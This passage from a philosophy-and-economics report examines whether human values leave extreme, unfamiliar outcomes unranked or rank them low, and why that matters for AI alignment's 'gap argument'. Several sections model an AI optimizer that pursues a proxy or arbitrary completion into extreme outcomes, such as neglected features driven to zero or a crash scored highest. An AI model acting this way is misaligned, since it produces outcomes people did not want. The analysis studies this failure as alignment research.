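# Are human values silent about extreme, unfamiliar outcomes, or averse to them?

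## What it means for values to be silent or averse

A value ordering ranks outcomes, from desserts to futures for humanity, by how good a person or group considers them. Economists usually assume that such an ordering is complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, it ranks one above the other or ranks them equal. Some philosophers and economists think human values instead form a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked.

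Whether human values are silent about extreme outcomes or averse to them matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on the values of the people they serve. One argument in the field, the gap argument, starts from the claim that strong optimization leads to outcomes far from anything people have experienced. If human values don't rank such outcomes, the future depends on whatever rule fills in the missing rankings rather than on those values. The reply is that people do rank these outcomes, placing them low because they dislike extreme or strange worlds, so a system that filled in the rankings faithfully would avoid them. Lacking a ranking is easy to confuse with dislike, since either can lead a person to reject a strange world.

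Many alignment methods assume completeness. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that common methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a system on people's judgements, model preferences with a single reward function. Because that function assigns each outcome one number, it can't leave any pair of outcomes unranked. The researchers list partial orders and vector-valued utilities among the alternatives.

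### Orderings with gaps

The notation x ≽ y means "x is at least as good as y". If x ≽ y but not y ≽ x, x is better. If both hold, x and y are equally good. If neither holds, they are incomparable. An ordering is complete if no pair is incomparable. A partial ordering must still be transitive, meaning that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

A completion of a partial ordering is a full ranking that keeps all its comparisons and adds the missing ones. Suppose a person ranks A+ above A but does not rank B against either. This ordering has five completions, in which B comes first, ties with A+, falls between A+ and A, ties with A, or comes last. The person's own ordering gives no reason to choose one completion over another.

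An ordering is silent about an outcome when it leaves that outcome incomparable with the relevant alternatives. It is averse to an outcome when it ranks the outcome below a familiar alternative, at least partly because the outcome is strange or extreme. An outcome can also rank low for other reasons. Most people rank a world of constant torture below the present, for example, but its strangeness has little to do with that.

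Values can also be silent about two outcomes in one respect but not in another. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, argues that two things can be incomparable only with respect to some consideration. Two careers, for example, may be incomparable for well-being but comparable for economic security. So a person can be certain that a strange world is richer and healthier than ours and still have no overall ranking of the two. The gap argument is about the overall ranking.

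### The small-improvement test

Someone who cannot choose between two options does not necessarily find them equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued this in 1986 with an example that Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh retell in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. Suppose the legal career is then improved slightly, say with a higher salary. If the two careers were equally good, the improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, because whatever is better than one of two equals is better than the other. Raz thought it need not be better, which would mean that the original two careers were not equally good.

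Ruth Chang named this the Small Improvement Argument. In *Hard Choices* (2017) she traces a first version to Ronald de Sousa in 1974 and cites experiments by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that people do make these judgements. Philosophers disagree about what the judgements show, and the disagreement bears on the gap argument.

Some hold that one career is better, or that the two are equal, and the chooser doesn't know which. Chang responds with an example in which the chooser is the authority on the comparison. Someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but she still finds neither tastier, even though she knows how both taste to her.

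Others, including John Broome, say that "better than" is vague, so it is neither true nor false that law is the better career. Gustafsson (2013) argues that the small-improvement argument fails because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate in this way. Chang herself thinks the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. To support this, she starts with a sculptor plainly less creative than Mozart and improves him by small steps until he is Michelangelo. If no small step in one respect can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Michelangelo and Mozart must be comparable too. The same reasoning would start with a miserable strange world, which clearly ranks below the present, and improve it by small steps into a splendid one, which must then also be comparable with the present.

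Vagueness and parity pose much the same problem as outright incomparability for an optimizer that has to pick one option, because all three leave neither option ranked above the other. Ignorance is different, because a ranking exists and more thought or information might reveal it. Here, "incomparable" means that the ordering ranks neither option above the other and does not rank them equal, which is broader than Chang's use of the term.

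### Many scorings instead of one

A set of scorings can represent two outcomes as incomparable, but a single scoring cannot, because it always ranks one higher or makes them equal. The set consists of the admissible utility functions, which are all the numerical scorings that fit a person's settled comparisons. One outcome ranks above another only if every function in the set scores it higher.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, put this idea on a formal footing for lotteries, that is, for options whose outcomes come with known probabilities. Their condition for ranking lottery p at least as high as lottery q is

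E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where U is the set of utility functions and E_p(u) is the average score of p under u. They prove that a transitive ordering has such a representation if it satisfies two standard axioms. Independence says that mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking alone. Continuity says that rankings survive when lotteries change gradually towards a limit. The theorem covers any finite list of outcomes and many infinite ones.

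Suppose the law career scores 8 for income and 4 for enjoyment, and the music career scores 3 for income and 8 for enjoyment. The person's settled comparisons narrow the weight on income only to between 0.3 and 0.6, and the rest of the weight goes to enjoyment.

| | Income weight 0.3 | Income weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 5.20 | 6.40 |
| Law with a small raise (income 8.5) | 5.35 | 6.70 |
| Music | 6.50 | 5.00 |

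Music scores higher at one end of the range of admissible weights and law scores higher at the other, so the careers are incomparable. The raise improves law's score at every weight but changes neither result, so this is a numerical example of the small-improvement test. The ordering is silent only when law's income score is between about 5.7 and about 12.3. Above 12.3, law wins at every admissible weight, and below 5.7, music does.

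One can always build a completion from such a set. An early draft of *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, under the pseudonym Manolo (2002), gives a method. It takes a list of functions that approximates the whole set, gives each a positive weight, and adds them up. The sum preserves every strict ranking, because at least one function favours the better option and none opposes it. But nobody can recover the original ordering from the sum. For example, at an income weight of 0.5, law scores 6.0 and music 5.5, and the half-point difference looks just like one the person cares about.

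The set can also represent a group, with one utility function per member. The group then ranks an outcome higher only if no member ranks it lower, so it can be silent even when every member has a complete ordering. For example, human values might be silent collectively about a strange world because half of humanity loves it and half detests it, which is different from each person's values being silent about it.

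### Extreme is not the same as strange

Writers on this subject often pair "extreme" with "strange." An extreme outcome has a very high or very low amount of some feature people care about. A strange outcome is unlike anything in the familiar range, which is the set of outcomes people have lived with or can compare with confidence.

A plague that kills a third of a continent's people is extreme in its number of deaths, but it is not strange. Europe has been through one, and nobody hesitates to call it worse than an ordinary year. A society in which neighbours merge their memories every night could be very strange without being extreme, with health, wealth and happiness about where they are today.

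Extremeness and unfamiliarity can produce silence in different ways. Multiplying every score in the career example by a hundred raises music's lead at the low weight from 1.3 points to 130, and law's lead at the high weight from 1.4 to 140. A disagreement over trade-offs that hardly matters in ordinary life becomes enormous at the extremes, even though income and enjoyment are familiar. The shared-memory society is unfamiliar, so people have no settled score for merged memories, and their past comparisons don't narrow the set of admissible functions on that point. Values may not be silent at all about an extreme outcome that involves no trade-off, such as a world like ours but without childhood cancer.

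### Four attitudes to a strange world

Suppose the shared-memory society also offers everyone ten extra years of healthy life, and a person declines to move there. At least four attitudes could explain her refusal.

A person who chooses to stay in the present world rather than move to a strange one may have values that are silent about which is better. Some of her admissible utility functions rank the strange world above the present and others rank it below, so she stays where she is without thinking the present better. Adding or removing two healthy years would not settle the matter.

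Her ordering may instead rank the strange world definitely below the present, no matter how many extra years or other benefits come with it. Every admissible function then gives the strange world the lower score. James Griffin called the underlying pattern, in which any amount of one value outranks any amount of another, "trumping".

If her aversion is milder, she weighs the strangeness of a world against the extra years it offers. Forty extra years may be more than enough to outweigh the strangeness, even if ten may not be. Strange worlds then start at a disadvantage, but she can still prefer the best of them to the present.

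Or she may object only to the transition. She doesn't want to lose the life she knows, but she would have had no complaint about the strange world if she had grown up in it. An optimizer could meet this objection by moving slowly, or by changing the world only for people not yet born. Neither would satisfy someone who thinks the strange world itself is worse.

A dispute about marriage shows how hard it can be to tell silence from a definite ranking. Raz considered a person who is indignant at an offer of money to leave a spouse for a month. He thought the refusal expressed a belief that companionship and money are incomparable. He denied that companionship is simply more valuable, because people who take the money would then be acting against reason. Chang replies that if the two were incomparable, neither should have priority, yet people refuse to sell the relationship and would gladly pay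 to have it. She calls this "emphatic comparability", meaning a ranking so firm that it looks like a refusal to compare. Similarly, a person who turns down every offer to enter a strange world, and would accept nearly any offer to leave one, ranks it below the familiar world, even if she says that the two cannot be compared.

All four attitudes differ from not knowing what the strange world would be like. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella 2012) separates indecisiveness in beliefs from indecisiveness in tastes. A person who is indecisive in beliefs has one utility function and several probability distributions she cannot choose between, while a person who is indecisive in tastes has one distribution and several utility functions. Silence, as defined above, is indecisiveness in tastes, and it would remain even after she had learned everything about life with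 merged memories. Ignorance is a more serious rival explanation here than in Chang's dessert argument, because that argument depends on the chooser having tasted both the sorbet and the pie, and nobody has lived in the shared-memory society.

### Telling them apart by what people do

In principle the attitudes lead to different behaviour. The table assumes that the person knows what the strange world is like.

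| Attitude | Small bonus for moving to the strange world | Small fee to keep away from it | Choice with no starting point | Option to put off the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Settles nothing | No reason to pay | No steady pattern | Puts it off, even at a small cost |
| Definite ranking below the present | Refuses, and refuses large ones too | Pays | Present | Chooses the present at once |
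| Discount for strangeness | Refuses until the benefits are large enough | Pays while the discount exceeds the benefits | Present, unless the benefits exceed the discount | Chooses at once |
| Dislike of the transition | Refuses unless it makes up for the upheaval | Pays, if she lives in the present | Whichever state is better | Chooses at once |

Refusing a small bribe is good evidence that a person isn't indifferent, but it is poor evidence for anything more specific. Indifference is common enough to be worth ruling out. In Gerasimou (2021), *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, 138 laboratory subjects faced 50 menus of gift-card pairs and could pick any number of items from each. Anyone who picked the whole menu got a random item from it, so subjects with a favourite had a reason not to pick everything. Of the 100 subjects whose choices came close to maximizing a utility function,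 83% were indifferent between at least two options. But the design assumes complete preferences, so a subject who picked two items because she couldn't rank them would count as indifferent.

*Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) shows that choices alone may still reveal whether someone is indifferent or undecided. An indifferent person treats both options alike in every menu, but an undecided person may not. If the better-paid legal career is added to the original choice between law and music, an undecided person would rule out the original legal career but could still reasonably choose music.

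Offering a larger benefit gives only limited help in telling silence from aversion, because a large enough benefit can end silence as well as outweigh a discount. But the choice changes differently as the benefit grows. A precise discount has one tipping point, where a slight change in the benefit reverses the choice, whereas silence has a range, such as 5.7 to 12.3 in the career example, within which small changes have no systematic effect.

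Paying to avoid the strange world is better evidence of dislike, but a single payment proves little. If the present and the strange world are incomparable, the present minus a small fee is probably incomparable with the strange world too, so someone whose values are silent can pay without being irrational. But if she pays every time, whether to stay in the present or to leave the strange world, it is hard to describe her values as silent.

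Removing the starting point does more than any of this to isolate dislike of the transition. Gerasimou (2015), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias*, models a chooser whose preferences are incomplete. When she already holds an option, she gives it up only for something she prefers to it. When she holds nothing and can rank none of the options, she chooses none of them. If she can't rank the present against a strange world, she therefore keeps whichever she already has. This looks like attachment, but she need not dislike anything. One way to remove the starting point is to ask which of the two worlds a stranger should be born into.

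The remaining possibility is to infer indecision from postponement. In *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, Danan (2005) assumes that a person is undecided between two options if and only if she strictly prefers postponing the choice to committing to either option now. He and Anthony Ziegelmeyer recruited subjects for two sessions and let them choose between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains, either immediately or at the later session. They paid a small bonus for committing immediately, so that subjects who did not care when they chose would not postpone. Enough subjects still postponed for the measure of incompleteness to differ significantly from zero. The options were simple, so complexity probably doesn't explain the result.

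However, people also postpone choices for reasons other than indecision. Gerasimou (2016) gives two in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*. The options may not be good enough, or there may be too many. He retells a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, could not choose and left with neither, although he would have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop. Offering each option alone helps distinguish indecision from dislike. A person who would accept each strange world alone but puts off choosing between them is undecided. If she also declines each one alone, she may just dislike them both. A person who does not know what the worlds are like may postpone to find out, so the test also needs a full description of each.

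Experimenters cannot give subjects a different civilization, so tests of how people value whole worlds have to be hypothetical. Evidence from experiments with gift cards and lotteries applies to whole worlds only by analogy.

A person's values can be averse to two strange worlds and still be silent about which of the two is better. Suppose she has two admissible utility functions, and both give the present a 10. One gives the shared-memory society a 6 and a second strange world, in which nobody has a fixed personality, a 3. The other reverses the 6 and the 3. She therefore ranks both strange worlds below the present but has no ranking between them. Every completion of her ordering puts the present on top, so her aversion decides the matter while the present is available. If the present is unavailable, the choice between the two strange worlds depends on which completion is used.

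## The argument that optimization ends where values are silent

Someone who dislikes two strange worlds and can't rank one against the other has little to fear while she can keep the present. According to the gap argument, strong optimization puts people in a worse position than hers, because their values don't place strange worlds below the present either. The argument has four premises:

1. Human values are a partial ordering.
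2. Strong optimization settles on extreme outcomes.
3. Extreme outcomes fall where the ordering is silent.
4. Where the ordering is silent, the result depends on the completion and not on the values.

If all four hold, an AI system could respect every comparison people have settled and still bring about a future that their values give them no reason to prefer to the present.

In this argument, "silent" has to mean that human values don't rank the optimizer's choice against ordinary alternatives, such as the present or a modest improvement on it. A partial ordering often leaves the best available options unranked against one another, but this does little harm when each is definitely better than what people have now.

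Premises 1, 2 and 4 are well supported, though each needs qualifying. The dispute is over premise 3. Anyone who replies that people are averse to extreme worlds denies that people's ordering is silent about those worlds.

### What fills the gaps

Support for treating human values as a partial ordering comes partly from small-improvement judgements, like the one about the lawyer and the clarinettist, and partly from political philosophy. Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values can't be measured on a single scale. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) applies this to AI, arguing that if Berlin is right, no single utility function can represent human values completely. Better measurement wouldn't help, because on Berlin's view there are no correct weights to discover.

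Even so, the gap argument requires gaps among the outcomes that a strong optimizer would choose, whereas a single unranked pair anywhere is enough to make an ordering partial. Conflicts between liberty and equality in ordinary politics don't establish that there are gaps among those outcomes.

Gaps matter because a system that acts has to choose. Spizzirri considers designers who accept that values are plural and have their system keep a Pareto frontier, the set of options from which any gain on one objective would mean a loss on another. The system must still pick one option from the frontier. If it applies an implicit weighting, it brings back the common scale that the designers had given up. If it breaks the tie arbitrarily, its choice no longer reflects human values. It could ask a person each time, but that doesn't scale to a system that makes very many decisions. Where values are silent,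 the person also has no ranking to report, and her answer may depend on her mood or on the wording of the question.

Training often fills gaps in people's preferences before anyone has thought about them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that preference data collectors generally make participants choose between two alternatives and don't accept "incomparable" as an answer. Someone who can't rank law against music still has to pick one. The reward model may then learn a small difference from that choice, much like the half-point in the career example, and an optimizer will act on it.

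*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) similarly argues that when a choice is hard in this way, there is no preference for the data to reveal. The paper allows that a system with enough good data could in principle learn to reproduce people's responses to hard choices. That would help mainly with the kinds of choice people have faced before. It would help less with a choice between civilizations, because there are no records of people making one.

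However, a completion can never rank an outcome first if another available outcome is definitely better. How much the choice of completion matters depends on which outcomes are left after ruling those out, and therefore on where optimization leads.

### Why optimizers go to extremes

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) define an optimizer as something that turns one probability distribution over states of the world into another. As its power grows, the average score never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability gathers on states that score close to the maximum. In one of their examples, the optimizer multiplies each state's probability by e^(k × score), where k is the optimizer's power, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

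Suppose an ordinary world scores 6, a strange world scores 10, and the strange world starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The strange world's probability rises to about 0.5% at k = 1, 23% at k = 2, and 94% at k = 3. Strong optimization can therefore make an outcome likely even if it is very unlikely under ordinary conditions.

This makes small errors in the score dangerous. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction whose two switches allow four settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains crash. An AI system agrees with them about the first three but gives the crash a score of 1. As the system becomes more powerful, the crash becomes practically certain. A completion can go wrong in a similar way, except that there is no correct score for it to depart from. If it happens to give one unranked outcome a very high number,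 a strong optimizer will pursue that outcome.

None of this shows that the highest-scoring outcomes are extreme. A score can be highest at a moderate amount of something, like sugar in a cake. But *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives a reason to expect extremes. In its model, a state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one feature means less of another. People want more of every feature, but the objective they give the AI, called a proxy, counts only some of them.

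The researchers prove that if the AI raises the proxy as far as possible and the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the proxy counts. The proxy would then score higher, so the world could not have been at the optimum.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. As the system optimizes, overall utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls quickly.

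If no feature can go below zero, the best allocation is 5 of each feature, for a total of 20. The proxy is highest with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two features, which lowers the total to about 14.1.

The result describes where optimization ends, but not how soon it gets there. It also assumes an AI that pushes its objective as far as possible, which some proposed designs don't do. A quantilizer, for example, selects from a top fraction of the available actions instead of always choosing the best one. The gap argument is much weaker for such a system.

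### When extremes do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving a feature to its minimum "may not even be suboptimal", since gains elsewhere could outweigh the loss. They therefore add a condition under which it does harm, which the philosopher Sven Neth calls Compactness. For any level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level must be closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable. If this condition holds and an omitted feature can fall far enough, optimizing any proxy of this kind eventually takes utility below any given level.

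*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) argues that Compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. In its example, only happiness, x, and beauty, y, matter, and true value is x + y. Neither happiness nor beauty can be negative, and resources limit them to combinations where 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. True value is highest at about (3.32, 3.32), where it is 6.64. Optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness leads to about (4.25, 0), where true value is 4.25.

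Whether this counts as a loss depends on the starting point. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if people start at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if they start at (2, 2). In the second case, they are better off than if the AI had done nothing. Compactness holds in both cases, but it guarantees harm only if the omitted feature can fall low enough, and here beauty cannot fall below zero.

Compactness is too strong because it rules out any utility function that limits how bad things can get. Neth shows this by applying an S-shaped function that squeezes the total between 0 and 1. The new function ranks every state as before, and the proxy still leads to the same corner, but the condition now fails. This suggests that the condition doesn't identify what makes proxies harmful.

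He offers two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Fully optimizing the proxy then never produces the best outcome. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's state. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than when they started.

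Neth's example is a university department that maximizes the number of papers it publishes. It may gain by letting each paper become slightly less significant. But if its papers become as insignificant as possible, no number of them will make up for the loss. Actual Balance seems plausible for a proxy that leaves out something important, but it is an assumption about the world that one would have to defend case by case.

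### From omitted features to unranked outcomes

The proxy theorem is about features that an objective leaves out, whereas the gap argument is about pairs of outcomes that people's values leave unranked. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people have a true utility function that gives every state a number, so no pair is unranked. The AI goes wrong because it optimizes a different objective, which leaves out some of the features people value.

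The conditions for harm even count somewhat against the gap argument. Compactness requires that worlds far enough out are undesirable if they are feasible at all. Actual Balance requires that people's values rank the present above every state in which the neglected feature is at its minimum. Neth notes that this ranking need not be complete, so the condition can apply to a partial ordering. But where it applies, people's values definitely rank the state the optimizer reaches below the present, so they aren't silent about it. A defender of the gap argument can therefore use the theorem to show that optimizers go to extremes, but can't use these conditions to explain what is wrong with the extremes.

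To connect the theorem with silence, one has to replace the true utility function with a set of admissible ones and treat the completion as the proxy. Suppose that in Neth's example one admissible function counts only happiness and another counts only beauty. A completion that gives nearly all its weight to happiness then leads the optimizer close to (4.25, 0). The first function ranks that world above (3, 3) and the second ranks it below, so the ordering is silent between (3, 3) and the world the optimizer reached.

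If the completion instead weights the two functions equally, the optimizer goes to (3.32, 3.32), which both functions rank above (3, 3). The theorem doesn't apply here, because equal weighting omits nothing. Neth distinguishes this kind of proxy, an unweighted sum that stands in for unknown weights, from the kind the theorem covers. Cross and colleagues give a condition under which catastrophic proxies can depend on every feature people care about. But they too assume a human value function that gives each state a number, so their result is about an AI getting human values wrong and doesn't cover cases where people have no ranking.

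The optimizer in Neth's example tends towards balance because each extra unit of a feature, such as happiness, takes more resources than the last. When resources achieve more if they all go to one thing, even an optimizer that counts everything may choose a lopsided world. Premise 2 is therefore plausible as a tendency, at least for objectives that omit something or worlds where specialization is more efficient, but it doesn't always hold.

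### Why extremes might fall in the gaps

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish several ways this happens. In one, extremal Goodhart, selecting for a high value of the measure pushes the world into conditions unlike those in which people saw the measure track their goal. They compare this to the relationship between height and wind speed, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so someone who learned it near the ground would mispredict wind speeds higher up.

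This links extremeness to strangeness, since a world with an extreme score may be unlike any that people know. But it still assumes that the goal determines how good such a world is, so that the measure can be inaccurate. Premise 3 requires that the goal not determine this.

Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, describes how this could happen. He starts with the observation that even when two traits are strongly correlated, the person with the most of one seldom has the most of the other. For example, the person with the strongest grip usually doesn't have the strongest arm. Measures of happiness also diverge at the top. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people are asked about positive emotions, and African countries when people are asked how meaningful life is.

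Alexander suggests that people learn the word "happy" from easy cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. Those cases fit several definitions equally well. Finland might score 5 and Costa Rica 4 under one person's definition, while Costa Rica scores 5 and Finland 4.5 under another's. Both people will call Costa Rica happier than North Korea, so they may never notice that their definitions differ.

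He thinks morality works the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think morality consists of rules all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor, but they disagree about the extremes. He says, half-jokingly, that a utilitarian would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a believer would have everyone sing songs of praise in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares this to the Bay Area's rail map. Several lines share the track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which one a passenger takes along that stretch. After West Oakland, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on the other side of the map.

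In this report's terms, each line is an admissible utility function. All of a person's settled comparisons lie on the shared track, so they can't determine which line is hers. Rats on heroin rank very high on one line and very low on another, so the ordering is silent about them. If the lines belonged to different people, only the group's ordering would have to be silent. But Alexander finds the same divergence within himself, so his picture is relevant to a single person's values too.

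But his description of how it feels suggests aversion. He writes that a world that follows one line perfectly and runs opposite to another "seems repugnant even to me", and that the reverse does too. A person whose values were silent might feel torn or have no reaction. Repugnance at both extremes looks like a judgement that each is worse than the ordinary world.

Alexander's principle of following all the lines at once explains this, because any world that follows only one line violates it. The admissible functions would then be those that reward following every line together, not the separate lines, and all of them could score both extremes below the present. In that case he would still have trouble choosing between Richmond and Warm Springs, but he would prefer staying on the shared track to either.

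One could resist this reading. A person can feel repugnance at an outcome that her considered values don't rank. Alexander also restricts his worry to people who, like him, think that morality depends on our conception of it. Someone who thinks that moral facts exist independently could answer that one of the lines is right and that the problem is our ignorance of which.

In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Charlie Steiner reaches a similar conclusion by considering how an AI would learn what people want. He denies that a person has a single set of true values for the AI to find. In a later post, *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, he calls extracting values from a human "a theory-laden act of inference". Somebody has to decide, for instance, which atoms count as part of the person and what to do if she says different things at different times. Different decisions lead to different models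 of what she wants, and more than one can be acceptable.

Steiner redescribes Goodhart's law on this basis. There are no true values to compare the AI's model with, only other reasonable models. When an AI optimizes hard for one model, it is likely to drive the world into states where the other models disagree with it. This supports premise 3 by giving it a mechanism: the models agree under ordinary conditions, but optimization favors states that one model scores unusually high, and the other models often disagree about those states.

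Yet Steiner isn't indifferent to those places. He denies that a wonderful but indescribable world is waiting there, and writes that the notion of human preferences breaks down, "which is bad". If no model of those preferences applied there, it would be hard to say why this is bad. His answer depends on a further preference about preferences, against ending up in such places at all, and a person who has that preference isn't silent about them.

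A commenter on the post points out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies. A dislike of unfamiliar worlds can't settle the choice then, unless some options are more unfamiliar than others.

Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI alignment, gives the cases that best fit premise 3. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, he imagines an AI chief executive that makes partly sentient teddy bears using some cloned human brain tissue. The public is appalled, the government bans further production and the company closes. But its shareholders now own the only bears, which are good listeners and raise their owners' status. Armstrong tried to make the result neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and he says he could judge it either way.

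Armstrong thinks people can judge cases like this by extending their existing values, but the outcome may depend on which analogy comes to mind first. Someone may approve of the teddies if they think of pets first, but not if they think of servants first. If the order of the analogies changes the verdict, their earlier values didn't determine it. Armstrong calls such values "under- (but not un-)defined", since they still exclude some answers as stupid.

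This is better evidence of silence than Alexander's rail map, because the reaction he describes contains no strong dislike. But he expects readers to want more information, including whether the teddies can suffer, so some of their hesitation comes from ignorance rather than from silent values. He also tried to choose an ambiguous case, so the example shows that values can be silent about a strange outcome, but not that they usually are.

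The teddy example also suggests that an AI could reach the gaps in our values without maximizing anything. Armstrong argues that a superintelligent AI can't avoid morally ambiguous side effects. Even if it only sets up an ordinary company, an employee might use the salary to start making teddies. The AI could foresee this, so it would have to decide whether the benefits of preventing it outweigh the drawbacks.

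An earlier post, Armstrong's *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* (2019), is less one-sided. He considers a race of beings created to be slaves and happy to serve. We normally associate slavery with unwillingness and suffering, which are absent here. Some preferences survive, such as not wanting to be a slave oneself. Others lose the associations that gave them force, so he expects preferences about such worlds to be weak in general, which is close to saying that values are silent about them.

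But he also finds it better to have robots without consciousness than willing conscious slaves, and better to grow meat in a vat than to breed animals that want people to eat them. In both rankings, the world with the strange new minds is the worse one. Armstrong proposes that an AI should penalize such worlds by default, and concedes that the person whose values it is learning "might not have" that preference herself. Her values are averse to such worlds if the penalty records something she already values, and silent about them if the penalty adds something from outside.

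All this evidence comes from the reflections of a few writers. Alexander and Steiner both explain well why different ways of extending a person's values would diverge, but they then describe the outcomes where this happens as repugnant or bad. Armstrong's two posts support different conclusions. Divergence alone doesn't establish premise 3, because scorings that diverge about strange worlds can still all rank the present above them, as they did with the shared-memory society.

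### A worked example

An example shows how the whole argument could work and where it could fail. Suppose only pleasure and achievement matter, and a person's settled comparisons leave her with two admissible functions. One gives pleasure a weight of 0.8 and achievement 0.2, and the other reverses the weights. Besides the present world, three others are available: a modest improvement, a strange world with a great deal of pleasure and no achievement, and a strange world with a great deal of achievement and no pleasure.

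| Outcome | (Pleasure, achievement) | Score with pleasure at 0.8 | Score with pleasure at 0.2 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Modest improvement | (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| World of pleasure | (20, 0) | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| World of achievement | (0, 20) | 4 | 16 | 10 |

Both functions rank the improvement above the present, so her values do too. Each of the two strange worlds scores higher than the present on one function and lower on the other, so her values don't rank either world against the present. They also don't rank either world against the improvement, or the two worlds against each other.

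Suppose a designer completes the ordering with equal weights. Each strange world scores 10 and the improvement scores 6, so a strong optimizer passes over the one change that her values definitely favour. The two strange worlds tie, so even their order in a list could decide whether she gets a life without achievement or a life without pleasure.

No weighting of pleasure and achievement, equal or otherwise, puts the improvement first. The world of pleasure beats it whenever pleasure has a weight above 0.3, the world of achievement beats it whenever that weight is below 0.7, and at least one of these conditions always holds. The improvement could come first only under a different kind of rule, such as judging each world by its lower score.

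So far the example behaves as the gap argument predicts, but her values need not be silent about an extreme outcome. A third strange world, (40, 0), has twice as much pleasure and still no achievement. It scores 32 on one function and 8 on the other. Both scores are higher than the improvement's 6, so her values definitely rank this more extreme world above the improvement, and the completion doesn't affect that comparison.

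The ordering does not rank a strange world with no achievement against the improvement only when that world's pleasure is between 7.5 and 30. Below 7.5, both functions rank the improvement higher, and above 30, both rank the strange world higher. The choice between (40, 0) and (0, 40) would still depend on the completion, because the ordering does not rank them against each other, but either would be better for her than the improvement by her own values.

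Many people will find this hard to accept, and the example depends on assuming that pleasure keeps adding value at the same rate forever. If pleasure beyond 20 added nothing, (40, 0) would score 16 and 4, just as (20, 0) does, and no amount of pleasure would take the world out of the gap. Nor would any amount be enough if one admissible function gave pleasure no weight.

The functions also include no penalty for lopsidedness itself. Suppose both deduct 12 points from any world that lacks pleasure or achievement entirely. Then (20, 0) scores 4 and −8, and (0, 20) scores −8 and 4. Both worlds fall below the present on each function, so every completion ranks the improvement above them, as expected if the reply to the gap argument is right. But (40, 0) now scores 20 and −4, so it is unranked again. The deduction moves the range of silence from between 7.5 and 30 to between 22.5 and 90. Aversion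 of this size would protect her from an optimizer that can reach only the nearer worlds, but a more powerful one could still reach the worlds in the gap beyond them.

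## How people react to strange and extreme good worlds

A deduction for lopsided worlds, like the 12 points in that example, protects people only if their values include such a deduction. To find out, researchers have asked people how long they would like to live, how appealing they find various utopias, and whether they would exchange their lives for a perfect simulation.

According to Premise 3, people's values are silent about extreme outcomes, so their answers matter most where they show whether people rank an outcome low or don't rank it at all. Whether answers can show this depends partly on the options people are given. A person whose values are silent needs an option such as "not sure", and some of the best-known studies don't offer one.

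### How much of a good thing people want

Asking people about one familiar good at a time tests how they react to outcomes that are extreme but not very strange. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions what level of each good they would choose if they could choose freely. For health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem, people answered on a scale from 0 to 100. The top of the happiness scale meant "only happiness, no sadness ever". For intelligence and lifespan they wrote in a number, or, for lifespan, could write "Forever". A second study asked the same questions in 27 countries and kept the 5,650 people who lived in the country being sampled and passed an attention check.

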